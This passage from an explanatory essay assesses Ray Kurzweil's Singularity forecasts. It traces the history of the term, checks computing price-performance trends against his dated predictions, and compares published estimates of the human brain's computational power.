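# Kurzweil's Singularity and Brain-Like Computers: Is One a Step Toward the Other?

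## What does Kurzweil predict, and what is a brain-like computer?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who has worked in artificial intelligence (AI) for some sixty years. He predicts that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have merged with machine intelligence far greater than their own. He calls the merger the Singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a route to it in which computers match the brain's processing power, scientists work out how the brain thinks, and machines then use the same methods at electronic speed. In an Edge interview, *The Singularity*, he said he expected the computers of fifteen or twenty years later to follow "biologically inspired models", which engineers would devise largely by understanding the brain.

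People use both of the key terms loosely. "Singularity" has at least three meanings, and "brain-like" describes machines that have little in common.

### Where the word "singularity" comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero, and is undefined at zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down.

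The use of "singularity" for human history goes back to John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers. In a 1958 memoir, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue as before. Kurzweil attributes the sentence to von Neumann, but it is Ulam's summary of what the two men discussed.

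In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism that many people now associate with the singularity, though he did not use that word. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, connected the word to this idea. He wrote of a "technological singularity" in *Omni* magazine in 1983 and returned to it in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, where he expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. Vinge was most interested in the idea that people cannot predict, or even write convincing fiction about, what minds much greater than their own would do.

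As an inventor in the 1970s, Kurzweil noticed that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. He began to model technology trends so that his products would suit the world at the time of their launch, and he later based his forecasts on these models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, sorted these ideas into "three major schools of thought" in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). The first, accelerating change, holds that technological progress speeds up because it builds on itself, typically following smooth exponential curves that allow forecasts. The second, the intelligence explosion, is Good's loop of machines designing better machines. The third, the event horizon, is named after the boundary of a black hole and refers to Vinge's point beyond which prediction fails. LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, lists Kurzweil as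 the representative of accelerating change.

Kurzweil's version starts there but also draws on the other two. It rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. In 2005 he held that the overall rate of technical innovation was doubling every decade, and he concluded that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Good's loop appears late in this process, when machines that can read and change their own programs improve themselves in a cycle that unaided people cannot follow. Kurzweil thinks this cycle will sustain the exponential improvement once human designers have become too slow. He accepts the event horizon only in a weak form, since he expects growth to stay finite and finds it difficult, "although not impossible",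 to say what lies beyond.

Yudkowsky saw a tension in this kind of mixture. If the familiar trends continue smoothly after machines become smarter than people, there is neither the sudden upswing Good described nor the barrier to prediction Vinge described.

Kurzweil also differs from Good and Vinge over who becomes more intelligent. Good expected an explosion that would leave human intelligence "far behind", whereas Kurzweil expects people to take part by joining their brains to machines. He even writes that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological".

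### The dated predictions

The 2005 book contains a chain of dates, each of which depends on those before it.

| Date | Milestone | What has to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Supercomputers match the brain's processing power | Hardware |
| About 2020 | A computer costing $1,000 does the same | Cheaper hardware |
| Mid-2020s | Effective software models of human intelligence | Knowledge of how the brain works |
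| By the end of 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test | Hardware and software together |
| 2045 | The Singularity | Merger with vastly greater machine intelligence |

Kurzweil measures processing power in calculations per second (cps) and puts the brain at about 10¹⁶ cps. His trend line for personal computers reached that level only in 2025. He put the $1,000 machine earlier, at about 2020, by counting on special chips for repetitive calculations and the idle capacity of other computers on the internet.

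Kurzweil's date of 2029 depends on software as well as hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument, cites a passage in which he calls computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient". He considers the software of intelligence "even more critical", and he expects to get it by studying the brain.

Kurzweil's milestone for 2029 is a machine that passes the Turing test, which is narrower than full human-level AI, a machine that can do all the kinds of mental work a person can. In the test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil takes a pass as a sign of intelligence indistinguishable from a human's. He has a bet on the date with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules they made harder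 than those of most versions of the test.

For 2045 he offers a calculation. Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ cps each come to 10²⁶ cps for the whole of humanity. In the early 2030s, he estimates, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ cps, and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000:

10⁹ × 10¹⁷ cps = 10²⁶ cps

So the computers made in a single year would equal all living human brains in computing power. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps, so the same budget would yield 10³⁵ cps, a billion times the human total. He places the Singularity at this later point because he thinks equality would not yet be a profound expansion of intelligence. AI Impacts finds it unclear why a billionfold excess would transform society but equality would not. It also notes that the calculation is mismatched, because it compares one year's production of computers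 with the entire existing stock of brains.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both 2029 and 2045, along with the law of accelerating returns. He now estimates that the amount of computation a fixed sum buys doubles about every sixteen months, compared with roughly every year in the earlier book. He credits deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, with re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of human thought. He is also more specific about the merger, writing that people will connect the upper levels of the neocortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s.

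Kurzweil's predictions of how much intelligence will grow vary widely. In his 2005 book, he defines the Singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions", and elsewhere in the book he predicts machine intelligence trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of the century. In 2024 he wrote that people would extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045", and he used nearly the same words in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*. The figures do not all measure the same thing. The billion in his calculation compares a year's output of computers with all of humanity, while the millions refer to what a person's own mind gains. He has little reason to worry about the difference because his growth curves are so steep. In 2005 he calculated that if he had underestimated the computation needed to simulate a brain by a factor of a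 million, the Singularity would come only about fifteen years later.

### Four things that people call "brain-like"

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own signal when their combined effect is strong enough. The human brain has somewhat under a hundred billion neurons.

A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses differ in strength, and changes in their strength are one of the main ways a brain learns. Kurzweil estimates that the human brain has about a hundred trillion connections between neurons.

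A spike is an electrical signal that lasts about a thousandth of a second and runs along the neuron's output fibre. A neuron's spikes are all about the same size, so the information they carry depends on their timing and frequency. They travel at about a hundred metres per second, while signals in a computer travel at nearly the speed of light.

Engineers have borrowed from this system in four ways.

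The most familiar is the artificial neural network, a program of simple connected units that learns from data. Kurzweil describes how a basic one works. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the strength of the connection it came through, then adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the unit puts out 1, and otherwise 0. For example, a unit with a threshold of 0.8 that receives two inputs of 1, through connections of strength 0.6 and 0.3, gets a total of 0.9 and puts out 1. Most present-day networks use graded outputs instead of just 1 or 0. To train the network, a programmer runs it on examples and adjusts the strengths after each one, until its accuracy stops improving. The units are loosely like neurons and the strengths loosely like synapses, but researchers devised the method before they knew in any detail how the brain's networks are connected. GPT-4, the language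 model that OpenAI released in 2023, is an artificial neural network that runs on conventional chips and is not a model of anyone's brain.

Neuromorphic hardware has circuits that imitate nervous tissue. A conventional computer keeps its memory apart from its processor and uses much of its time and energy moving data between them. A neuromorphic chip places memory beside the processing, as a synapse does. Many such chips communicate by spikes, which are brief, timed pulses. This suits them to spiking neural networks, whose units communicate the same way, although these networks can also run on a laptop. Researchers have used Loihi, an experimental neuromorphic chip from Intel, to search for the shortest path between two points in a network. This search did not simulate a brain or require training a neural network on data.

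In detailed simulation, the model is the part that resembles a brain. A programmer writes equations for individual neurons and synapses, and a computer calculates what they do from one instant to the next. The most ambitious form is whole brain emulation, a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. It would need a connectome, which is a map of the neurons and their connections, and a good deal of knowledge about what each part does. The Swiss Blue Brain Project simulated a small piece of rat cortex on conventional supercomputers rather than neuromorphic hardware. Its model was not a trained network that could play a game or answer a question.

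An engineer can also borrow a single method from neuroscience without copying the rest of the biology. The 2005 book describes software by Lloyd Watts and his colleagues that works out where a sound is coming from. One cue it uses is the slight difference in when the sound reaches two separate sensors, just as people use the difference between their two ears. Kurzweil calls this functional simulation, meaning that the program reproduces what a region of the brain does without modelling each of its neurons. It doesn't need special hardware or a map of anyone's neural connections.

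The term "brain-like computer" is most useful when it covers only neuromorphic computers and brain emulations, which are modeled on the structure of nervous tissue. If it also covered artificial neural networks, every chatbot would be a brain-like computer, and there would be little point in asking whether AI needs one.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case in the 2005 book comes to five claims, and they differ in how much they ask of brain-like machines.

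1. Computing power keeps growing, because the price-performance of computing goes on rising exponentially. This does not need a brain-like machine. Any kind of hardware will do.

2. Computing power reaches the level of the human brain. This does not need one either, since the brain serves only as a yardstick.

3. Scientists learn the brain's methods, or copy them. Here the answer depends on the route. If scientists reverse-engineer the brain, that is, work out its principles well enough to build a machine that uses them, the result can be a program for an ordinary computer. If they copy a brain without understanding it, the result is an emulation, and so a brain-like machine by definition.

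4. Machines that use these methods reach human level. As Kurzweil stated it in 2005, this needs methods that come from the brain, but it does not need neuromorphic circuits. Machines built on other principles might reach human level too, and the argument could then continue without the third premise.

5. Human-level machines lead on to the Singularity. A machine that improves its own design can be of any construction, so this needs no brain-like machine. The merger does require some link between living brains and computers, but such an interface is a different device from a computer that resembles a brain.

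Kurzweil prefers the functional simulation route, which he considers enough to re-create human pattern recognition, intellect and emotional intelligence. He thinks modelling individual neurons is necessary only for "uploading", the transfer of a particular person's memories, skills and personality to a machine.

Kurzweil gives neuromorphic hardware a smaller place in the book, as one way that brain-scale computing might become cheap sooner. He refers to the work of Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology who used transistors in their natural analogue mode, where a signal can take any value in a range. One transistor can then multiply two numbers, which takes thousands of transistors in a digital circuit. Kurzweil saw the time needed to design such circuits as a drawback, and he observed that most researchers who model brain regions preferred to write software for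 ordinary computers.

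## Has computing power grown as the prediction requires?

Kurzweil extended a growth curve to predict that supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power by about 2010, and $1,000 computers by 2020. Supercomputers did so almost on time. No $1,000 computer has yet, and if the price of computing keeps falling at the pace it has since 2005, one probably won't until the 2030s or later.

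### The law of accelerating returns

The law starts from a feedback loop. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2005 they were designing new models on existing computers, which worked out many of the details, and automated factories did most of the manufacturing. Because better computers help people make better computers, the pace of improvement depends on how good the machines already are. If C stands for computing capability, and its rate of change is proportional to C itself, then

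dC/dt = kC

and C grows exponentially. It doubles at regular intervals of about 0.69/k, so a larger k means faster doubling.

Investment creates a second feedback loop. As computing becomes cheaper and more useful, companies and governments spend more on improving it, which raises k. Kurzweil therefore expected the doubling time to shrink. He estimated that price-performance took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle of the century and about one year by 2005.

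Kurzweil accepts that no single technology can sustain exponential growth. Each follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a levelling off as engineers exhaust its possibilities. But he argues that as one technology nears its limit, researchers and money move to a successor that already has a small market. Around 1960, when engineers could no longer usefully shrink vacuum tubes, manufacturers were already putting transistors into portable radios. The S-curves, joined end to end, approximate one continuous exponential.

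Kurzweil's chart of 49 twentieth-century computers includes five of these technologies, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits. He expected it to end before 2020, when a sixth paradigm, three-dimensional molecular computing, would take over. He thought the most promising way to build it was with carbon nanotubes, cylinders of carbon atoms about a billionth of a metre wide that can work as transistors.

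### The growth rate behind the dates

In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that an ordinary personal computer could perform more than 10⁹ cps, and he projected that one would reach 10¹⁶ cps, his estimate for the brain, by 2025. Growth by that factor of 10⁷ takes roughly 23 doublings in 20 years, or one about every ten months.

The prediction requires computing power to double every ten months on average, and none of the processor trends in Kurzweil's book was that fast. The price of a transistor halved every 1.6 years, and processor speed doubled every 1.8 years. Kurzweil combined cheaper transistors with faster switching to get a doubling time of 1.1 years. He also compared a computer he had used as a student at MIT in 1967 with his own 2004 machine, and found that speed per dollar had doubled 24 times in 37 years, or once every 18.5 months. He thought that counting memory and better software would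 shorten this. The doubling time would have to keep shrinking to average ten months.

He brought the date forward to about 2020 by assuming that special-purpose chips would give a thousandfold gain in computation per dollar. That is ten doublings, which would take about eight years at his rate. He also estimated that using the idle capacity of computers on the internet, at least 99 per cent of their total, would add another factor of 100 to 1,000. Moving the date by five years takes a factor of only about sixty, so either gain alone would have been enough.

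The allowance for special-purpose chips was a good guess about where the industry was heading, since today's AI runs on roughly this kind of chip. But current measurements of price-performance already include that gain, so adding it again would count it twice. The argument from idle computers is weaker. One person with $1,000 can borrow other people's machines, but the owners have paid for them, and not everyone can borrow at the same time.

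### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil measures computing power in calculations per second (cps), while chip makers usually use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which count additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. He treats the two units as equal, converting a planned IBM machine's million gigaflops (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) directly into 10¹⁵ cps. He does not say how precise each calculation has to be, and precision now greatly affects speed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) compares graphics processors (GPUs) using 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven significant digits. Newer chips are much faster with 16-, 8- or even 4-bit numbers.

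Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, allows for this by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. It then divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, the result rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, adjusted for inflation. That is growth of 49 per cent a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years, which is slower than Kurzweil's one-year doubling. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly matched Kurzweil's rate by doubling within a year as buyers switched to the Blackwell chips of Nvidia, the company that dominates this market.

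Over longer periods the pace is slower. An older Epoch AI study of GPUs from 2006 to 2021 found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for GPUs used for machine learning. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted growth curves to chips released from 2007 to 2025. Performance per dollar rose by 40.8 per cent a year at 16 bits and 31.3 per cent at 32 bits, or a doubling about every 2.0 and 2.5 years respectively. At 64 bits, the precision that many scientific simulations need, chips with few 64-bit circuits improved by only 4.9 per cent a year. These figures use launch prices without adjusting for inflation, so the real gains were a little faster, but still much slower than a doubling every ten months. Even the sixteen-month doubling time in Kurzweil's 2024 book is shorter than the central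 estimate in either Epoch study.

The table shows how much computing power $1,000 now buys. The 64-bit row uses Nvidia's published peak speed for its H100 data-centre chip and the $26,000 that Epoch AI estimates buyers paid for one in 2025. The 32-bit row uses the GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card for home computers that Nvidia launched in January 2025 at $999. The other rows are converted from Epoch AI's average for late 2025.

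| Precision | Hardware | Operations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | H100 | 2.6 × 10¹² | About 4,000 times |
| 32-bit | RTX 5080 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | About 180 times |
| 16-bit | Average AI chip | 9 × 10¹³ | About 110 times |
| 8-bit | Average AI chip | 1.75 × 10¹⁴ | About 60 times |

These are peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach, and the prices leave out the rest of the computer. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's B300 is about three times faster with 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen values, than with 8-bit numbers. Using 4 bits would reduce the gap to a factor of around twenty.

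Kurzweil's 2025 projection was too high by a factor of about 60 at 8-bit precision, and he had expected to reach that level five years earlier. Closing the gap takes almost six more doublings. If each takes 1.7 years, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ operations per second around 2035. At 32-bit precision and the slower growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the date moves to the mid-2040s.

Slower growth also makes Kurzweil's later dates more sensitive to errors in the estimate of the brain's computation, so he can no longer treat such errors as minor. He calculated that an estimate a million times too low would delay those dates by fifteen years. With a doubling time of 1.7 years, the delay would be about thirty-four years.

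### How supercomputers kept to the schedule

Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was much more accurate. He expected them to reach 10¹⁶ cps at the end of the 2000s or in the early 2010s. In November 2011, the Top500 list, which ranks supercomputers by their speed on a 64-bit benchmark, put Japan's K computer just above 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Unlike a $1,000 computer, a supercomputer can become more powerful because its owner spends more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI machines had grown 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. That is faster than the rate Kurzweil needed for personal computers. But hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year. Higher spending therefore accounts for roughly 70 per cent of the doublings. The largest machine in March 2025, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company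 xAI, had about $7 billion of hardware and drew about 300 megawatts. If these trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts.

This fits Kurzweil's second loop, in which success attracts investment. It also shows the loop's limit, since no budget can nearly double every year for decades.

Chips improved differently from how he expected. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also used less power, so manufacturers could run each new generation faster without overheating it. Once shrinking transistors no longer allowed this, engineers gained speed mainly by doing more calculations at once. GPUs suited this approach because they apply the same instruction to many pieces of data, as neural networks require. In 2016 Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, and in 2017 it introduced tensor cores, units that multiply small grids of numbers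 in one step. Each of the first tensor cores performed 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the two changes together raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold.

Some of these gains are hard to repeat. A designer who has gone from 16 bits to 4 can halve the precision only twice more before reaching a single bit, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that such reductions will continue. The chips' launch prices have also risen by 14.8 per cent a year. Memory is falling behind. The rate at which a chip can fetch data from its main memory, per dollar of its price, has grown by only 7.8 per cent a year, doubling about every nine years. A program that moves a lot of data therefore benefits much less than the peak speeds suggest.

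Nanotubes have contributed nothing to this growth. When Kurzweil wrote, laboratories had made single nanotube transistors and a simple memory circuit, and a small company, Nantero, had put ten billion nanotube junctions on one wafer. Such demonstrations were hard to turn into reliable processors because nanotubes grow in all directions and some conduct all the time instead of switching. In 2019 engineers at MIT built a working 16-bit processor with about 14,000 nanotube transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have about 200 billion silicon transistors.

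Kurzweil was closer to right about three-dimensional chips. He had mentioned stacked silicon as a bridge to molecular computing, and Nvidia has used high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked silicon memory chips, in its data-centre chips since 2016. But his law describes a new kind of device taking over as the old one reaches its limits. That has not happened, and the industry has instead found more ways to use silicon.

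### Whether exponential growth can last

The physicist Paul Davies, who reviewed the 2005 book for *Nature*, objected that exponential growth never lasts. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, argues that Kurzweil's own numbers lead to an absurd result. They fit the progress of the whole twentieth century into twenty years at the pace of 2000, then into fourteen years and then into seven. If the intervals kept halving forever, unlimited progress would fit into less than half a century. Kurzweil expects growth to stay finite, but his prediction requires it to continue until 2045.

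The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, turned the objection into a mathematical one. He holds that natural growth follows a logistic curve, in which the rate of growth depends both on how much growth has already taken place and on how much remains:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. The two differ by 15 per cent only when growth has covered about 13 per cent of the distance to the ceiling. A forecaster who has only the early data can therefore fit an exponential very well without learning where growth will level off.

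Kurzweil answers that a new S-curve replaces each old one. Modis replies that a series of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve, as he says happened with Italy's railways, which were built in three waves. This is a fair point, because four successful replacements do not guarantee a fifth.

Modis also estimated how close the ceilings were. In his examples, growth began to seriously affect society at 7 to 13 per cent of its final level, which left room for at most a fourteenfold increase. Computing has already passed that limit. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, 32-bit performance per dollar rose about 130-fold between 2007 and 2025. Modis expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold from its 2012 level, but Nvidia's largest chip went from about 7 billion transistors in 2012 to 80 billion in 2022. He thought internet use outside the United States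 and the European Union would level off at 33 per cent of the population for some time, yet by 2024 about two-thirds of the world was online.

Modis's ceilings were therefore much too low, although he was right to expect a slowdown. Kurzweil's forecast required the doubling time to keep falling below one year. Computing power has kept growing exponentially, but its doubling time has been around two years for most of the period since he wrote.

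A physical limit may matter more than a statistical one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, estimates the most computation a dollar could ever buy. It multiplies the operations a joule of energy might support by the joules a dollar might buy, and spreads the cost over ten years. The result is 10²³ operations per dollar per year, compared with about 10¹⁸ for a $40,000 Nvidia chip. That leaves room for a 100,000-fold increase, or between sixteen and seventeen doublings.

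For $1,000, this ceiling comes to about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That is well above Kurzweil's figure for one brain, but about thirty million times below the 10²⁶ cps that his calculation for the Singularity assigns to $1,000 in the mid-2040s. If price-performance doubled every sixteen months from the end of 2025, as his own revised doubling time implies, $1,000 would buy nearly the same amount of computing as the ceiling allows at the start of 2045.

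Kurzweil would dispute this ceiling because he thinks computing will not approach its physical limits until late this century, partly because physics sets no minimum on the energy that a suitably designed computation must use. This may be true in principle, but no commercial computer works that way. The *GATE* estimate is also rough, and *GATE* warns that other bottlenecks could stop progress earlier. On present evidence, it looks possible to build the hardware for one human-level machine, but not the hardware his 2045 calculation requires.

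### Milestones and economic growth

The law covers more than computers. Kurzweil also plots the major events of biological and human history and finds that they come closer and closer together. The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked the events to fit the curve. In his defence, Kurzweil says he took lists from fifteen thinkers and reference works, each with its own criteria, and found the same acceleration in all of them. This answers the charge that he made the selection himself, but it doesn't remove the bias, because all fifteen lists come from people who knew far more about recent centuries than about the distant past and would naturally divide the recent period more finely.

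Someone who accepts the list can still draw the opposite conclusion from it. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Andrey Korotayev re-analysed the events in Kurzweil's book, from the formation of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA, and found that a very simple hyperbolic formula describes their timing surprisingly well. A hyperbolic formula rises to infinity at a particular date, so the trend has to break before then. Korotayev sees more reason to treat that date as the point where progress begins to slow than as the start of an unprecedented acceleration.

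Attempts to test the pattern against recent history have settled little, because counting milestones depends too much on judgement to decide between an exponential and a logistic curve. Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, calculated that an exponential trend would have produced major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. His logistic curve put the next one around 2033, possibly as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, then counted AI as a milestone that had already arrived, equal in importance to the internet, and moved the next to about 2050. Modis (2026) still concludes that the pace of change may soon start to fall. But if he can reclassify AI from a future milestone to a past one within a few years, a supporter of Kurzweil can just as easily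 find milestones for 2008, 2015 and 2018.

Economic statistics offer a harder test. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that cheap computing was about to set off explosive growth. He reasoned that if information can easily replace other inputs, such as labour and ordinary machinery, productivity growth should speed up and a rising share of income should go to capital. Some of his indicators, including capital's share, were moving in the predicted direction, but most were not, and he concluded that the Singularity was not near.

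Kurzweil's general answer to such findings, in 2005, was that official figures understate growth because they largely miss improvements in quality. He cited an estimate that existing goods became 1.5 per cent more valuable each year in ways that prices did not reflect. He may well be right about the level of growth, but an error of roughly the same size every year would not hide an acceleration. Kurzweil also pointed to US productivity, which had been growing faster since the mid-1990s and which he believed was entering its explosive phase. Productivity growth slowed again soon after his book came out. Modis expected US economic growth to decline steadily from 2013, but apart from the pandemic years it has stayed at roughly 2 to 3 per cent.

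## How much computation would match a human brain?

Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) for the human brain still looks reasonable, and may even be too high. But nobody has measured the brain's computation directly, and published estimates range from about 10¹² to well above 10²¹ cps. Much of the disagreement is about how much computation a single neuron performs. The true figure matters more than Kurzweil allowed, because computers are improving more slowly than he expected. If his estimate is far too low, they would need decades to make up the difference.

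### Kurzweil's arithmetic

In 2005 Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to match the whole brain by scaling up from the computation needed for parts whose work engineers could already reproduce.

One of his examples comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who studied the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its circuits detect edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, and make about ten million detections a second in all. From his experience with robot vision, Moravec estimated that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

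10⁷ detections per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

In the retina, 0.02 grams of tissue does the equivalent of 1,000 million instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, so scaling by weight gives 7.5 × 10¹³, or roughly 10¹⁴, instructions per second for the whole brain.

Lloyd Watts's software for locating sounds gives a similar result. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ cps. The brain regions responsible contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so multiplying by a thousand again gives 10¹⁴ cps for the whole brain.

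Kurzweil's highest figure comes from a University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The simulation covered 10⁴ neurons and needed 10⁸ cps, or 10⁴ cps per neuron. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵ cps.

He then adopted 10¹⁶, ten times the highest of these results, to leave a safety margin because reverse-engineering of the brain was still at an early stage.

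The agreement between the estimates, which Kurzweil thinks supports them, is weaker evidence than it seems because they all depend on the same assumption. Each is extrapolated from a region with a fairly well-defined job in sensing or movement, by assuming that the rest of the brain needs as much computation per gram or per neuron. If the areas responsible for language and planning need more, all the estimates are too low.

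Kurzweil believes that copying a particular person requires a model of individual neurons, and he estimated the computation needed from the number of connections between them. With 10¹¹ neurons and 1,000 connections each, the brain has 10¹⁴ connections. Each can pass on a signal every five milliseconds, or 200 times a second, for a total of about 10¹⁶ signals a second. He allowed 1,000 calculations per signal to capture the complicated interactions inside the receiving neuron, and arrived at 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

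In his Edge interview, Kurzweil had estimated that the brain performs "20 million billion" calculations per second. That figure uses the same count of connections and signals but assumes one calculation per signal instead of 1,000.

His later books lower the estimate. In 2012 he calculated about 10¹⁴ cps from the number of pattern-recognising circuits he believed the neocortex contains. In the 2024 book he treats 10¹⁶ as an upper bound and works with about 10¹⁴, mainly because neurons fire far less often than 200 times a second. At 8-bit precision, $1,000 now buys slightly more than 10¹⁴ operations per second. The machine he expected around 2020 has therefore arrived a few years late by the revised estimate, but is still short by a factor of about sixty by the one he used when he made the prediction. Good evidence supports the revision, but a forecast should be judged by its original target.

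### Counting spikes

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's computation. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task a brain can, given the right program. As before, one of Kurzweil's calculations counts as one FLOP.

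An estimate based on the brain is an estimate of how much computation would be enough to match it, and is weak evidence of the least that human-level AI could need. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You might work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel, but a better design could use fewer.

His main method is to count the signals that pass between neurons. He takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second, and allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike that arrives:

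10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The low firing rate is the largest difference from Kurzweil's count. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but they cannot all keep this up. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. At one spike a second, Kurzweil's estimate for copying a person falls from 10¹⁹ to about 10¹⁷.

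The low end of one FLOP assumes that a spike only adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's running total. The high end allows for the way a signal rises and fades at the synapse, and for processes not yet understood. Carlsmith thinks 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since most estimates put the precision of a synapse's strength below seven bits. He gets the same range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for the work of deciding when each neuron fires. He expects the changes through which the brain learns to fit within that range, and slower chemical signals to add little.

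Carlsmith gives less weight to Kurzweil's method of scaling up from one region. Signals in the retina flow almost entirely in one direction, unlike those in most of the brain. Newer models also suggest that Moravec's figure for the retina may be too low. Deep neural networks, which have many layers of units, need at least 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell when trained to predict the firing of the retina's output cells. For the eye's roughly one million output cells, the total is 10¹³ FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's estimate. But the researchers who trained these networks wanted accurate predictions and had little reason to limit computation, so a program that uses much less might do the retina's job equally well.

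Physics puts a rough upper limit on how much computation the brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that runs on about 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can perform no more than that many operations a second. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument persuasive, though not conclusive.

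A fourth method, which he did not examine closely, compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts used it to get an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. These are his personal judgements, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates. Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ is well within Carlsmith's main range.

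### How much one neuron computes

In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computing power at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a hundred thousand times Kurzweil's figure. He concluded that a singularity this century is unlikely.

Dettmers's main argument concerns dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives most of its signals. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, and one spike can strengthen signals in neighbouring branches. A simpler model treats dendrites as passive cables that carry signals to the cell body, which adds them up. Dettmers compares a neuron to a small convolutional network, a kind of artificial neural network often used to recognise images. He regards his total as a lower bound because it leaves out most of the chemistry inside the cell.

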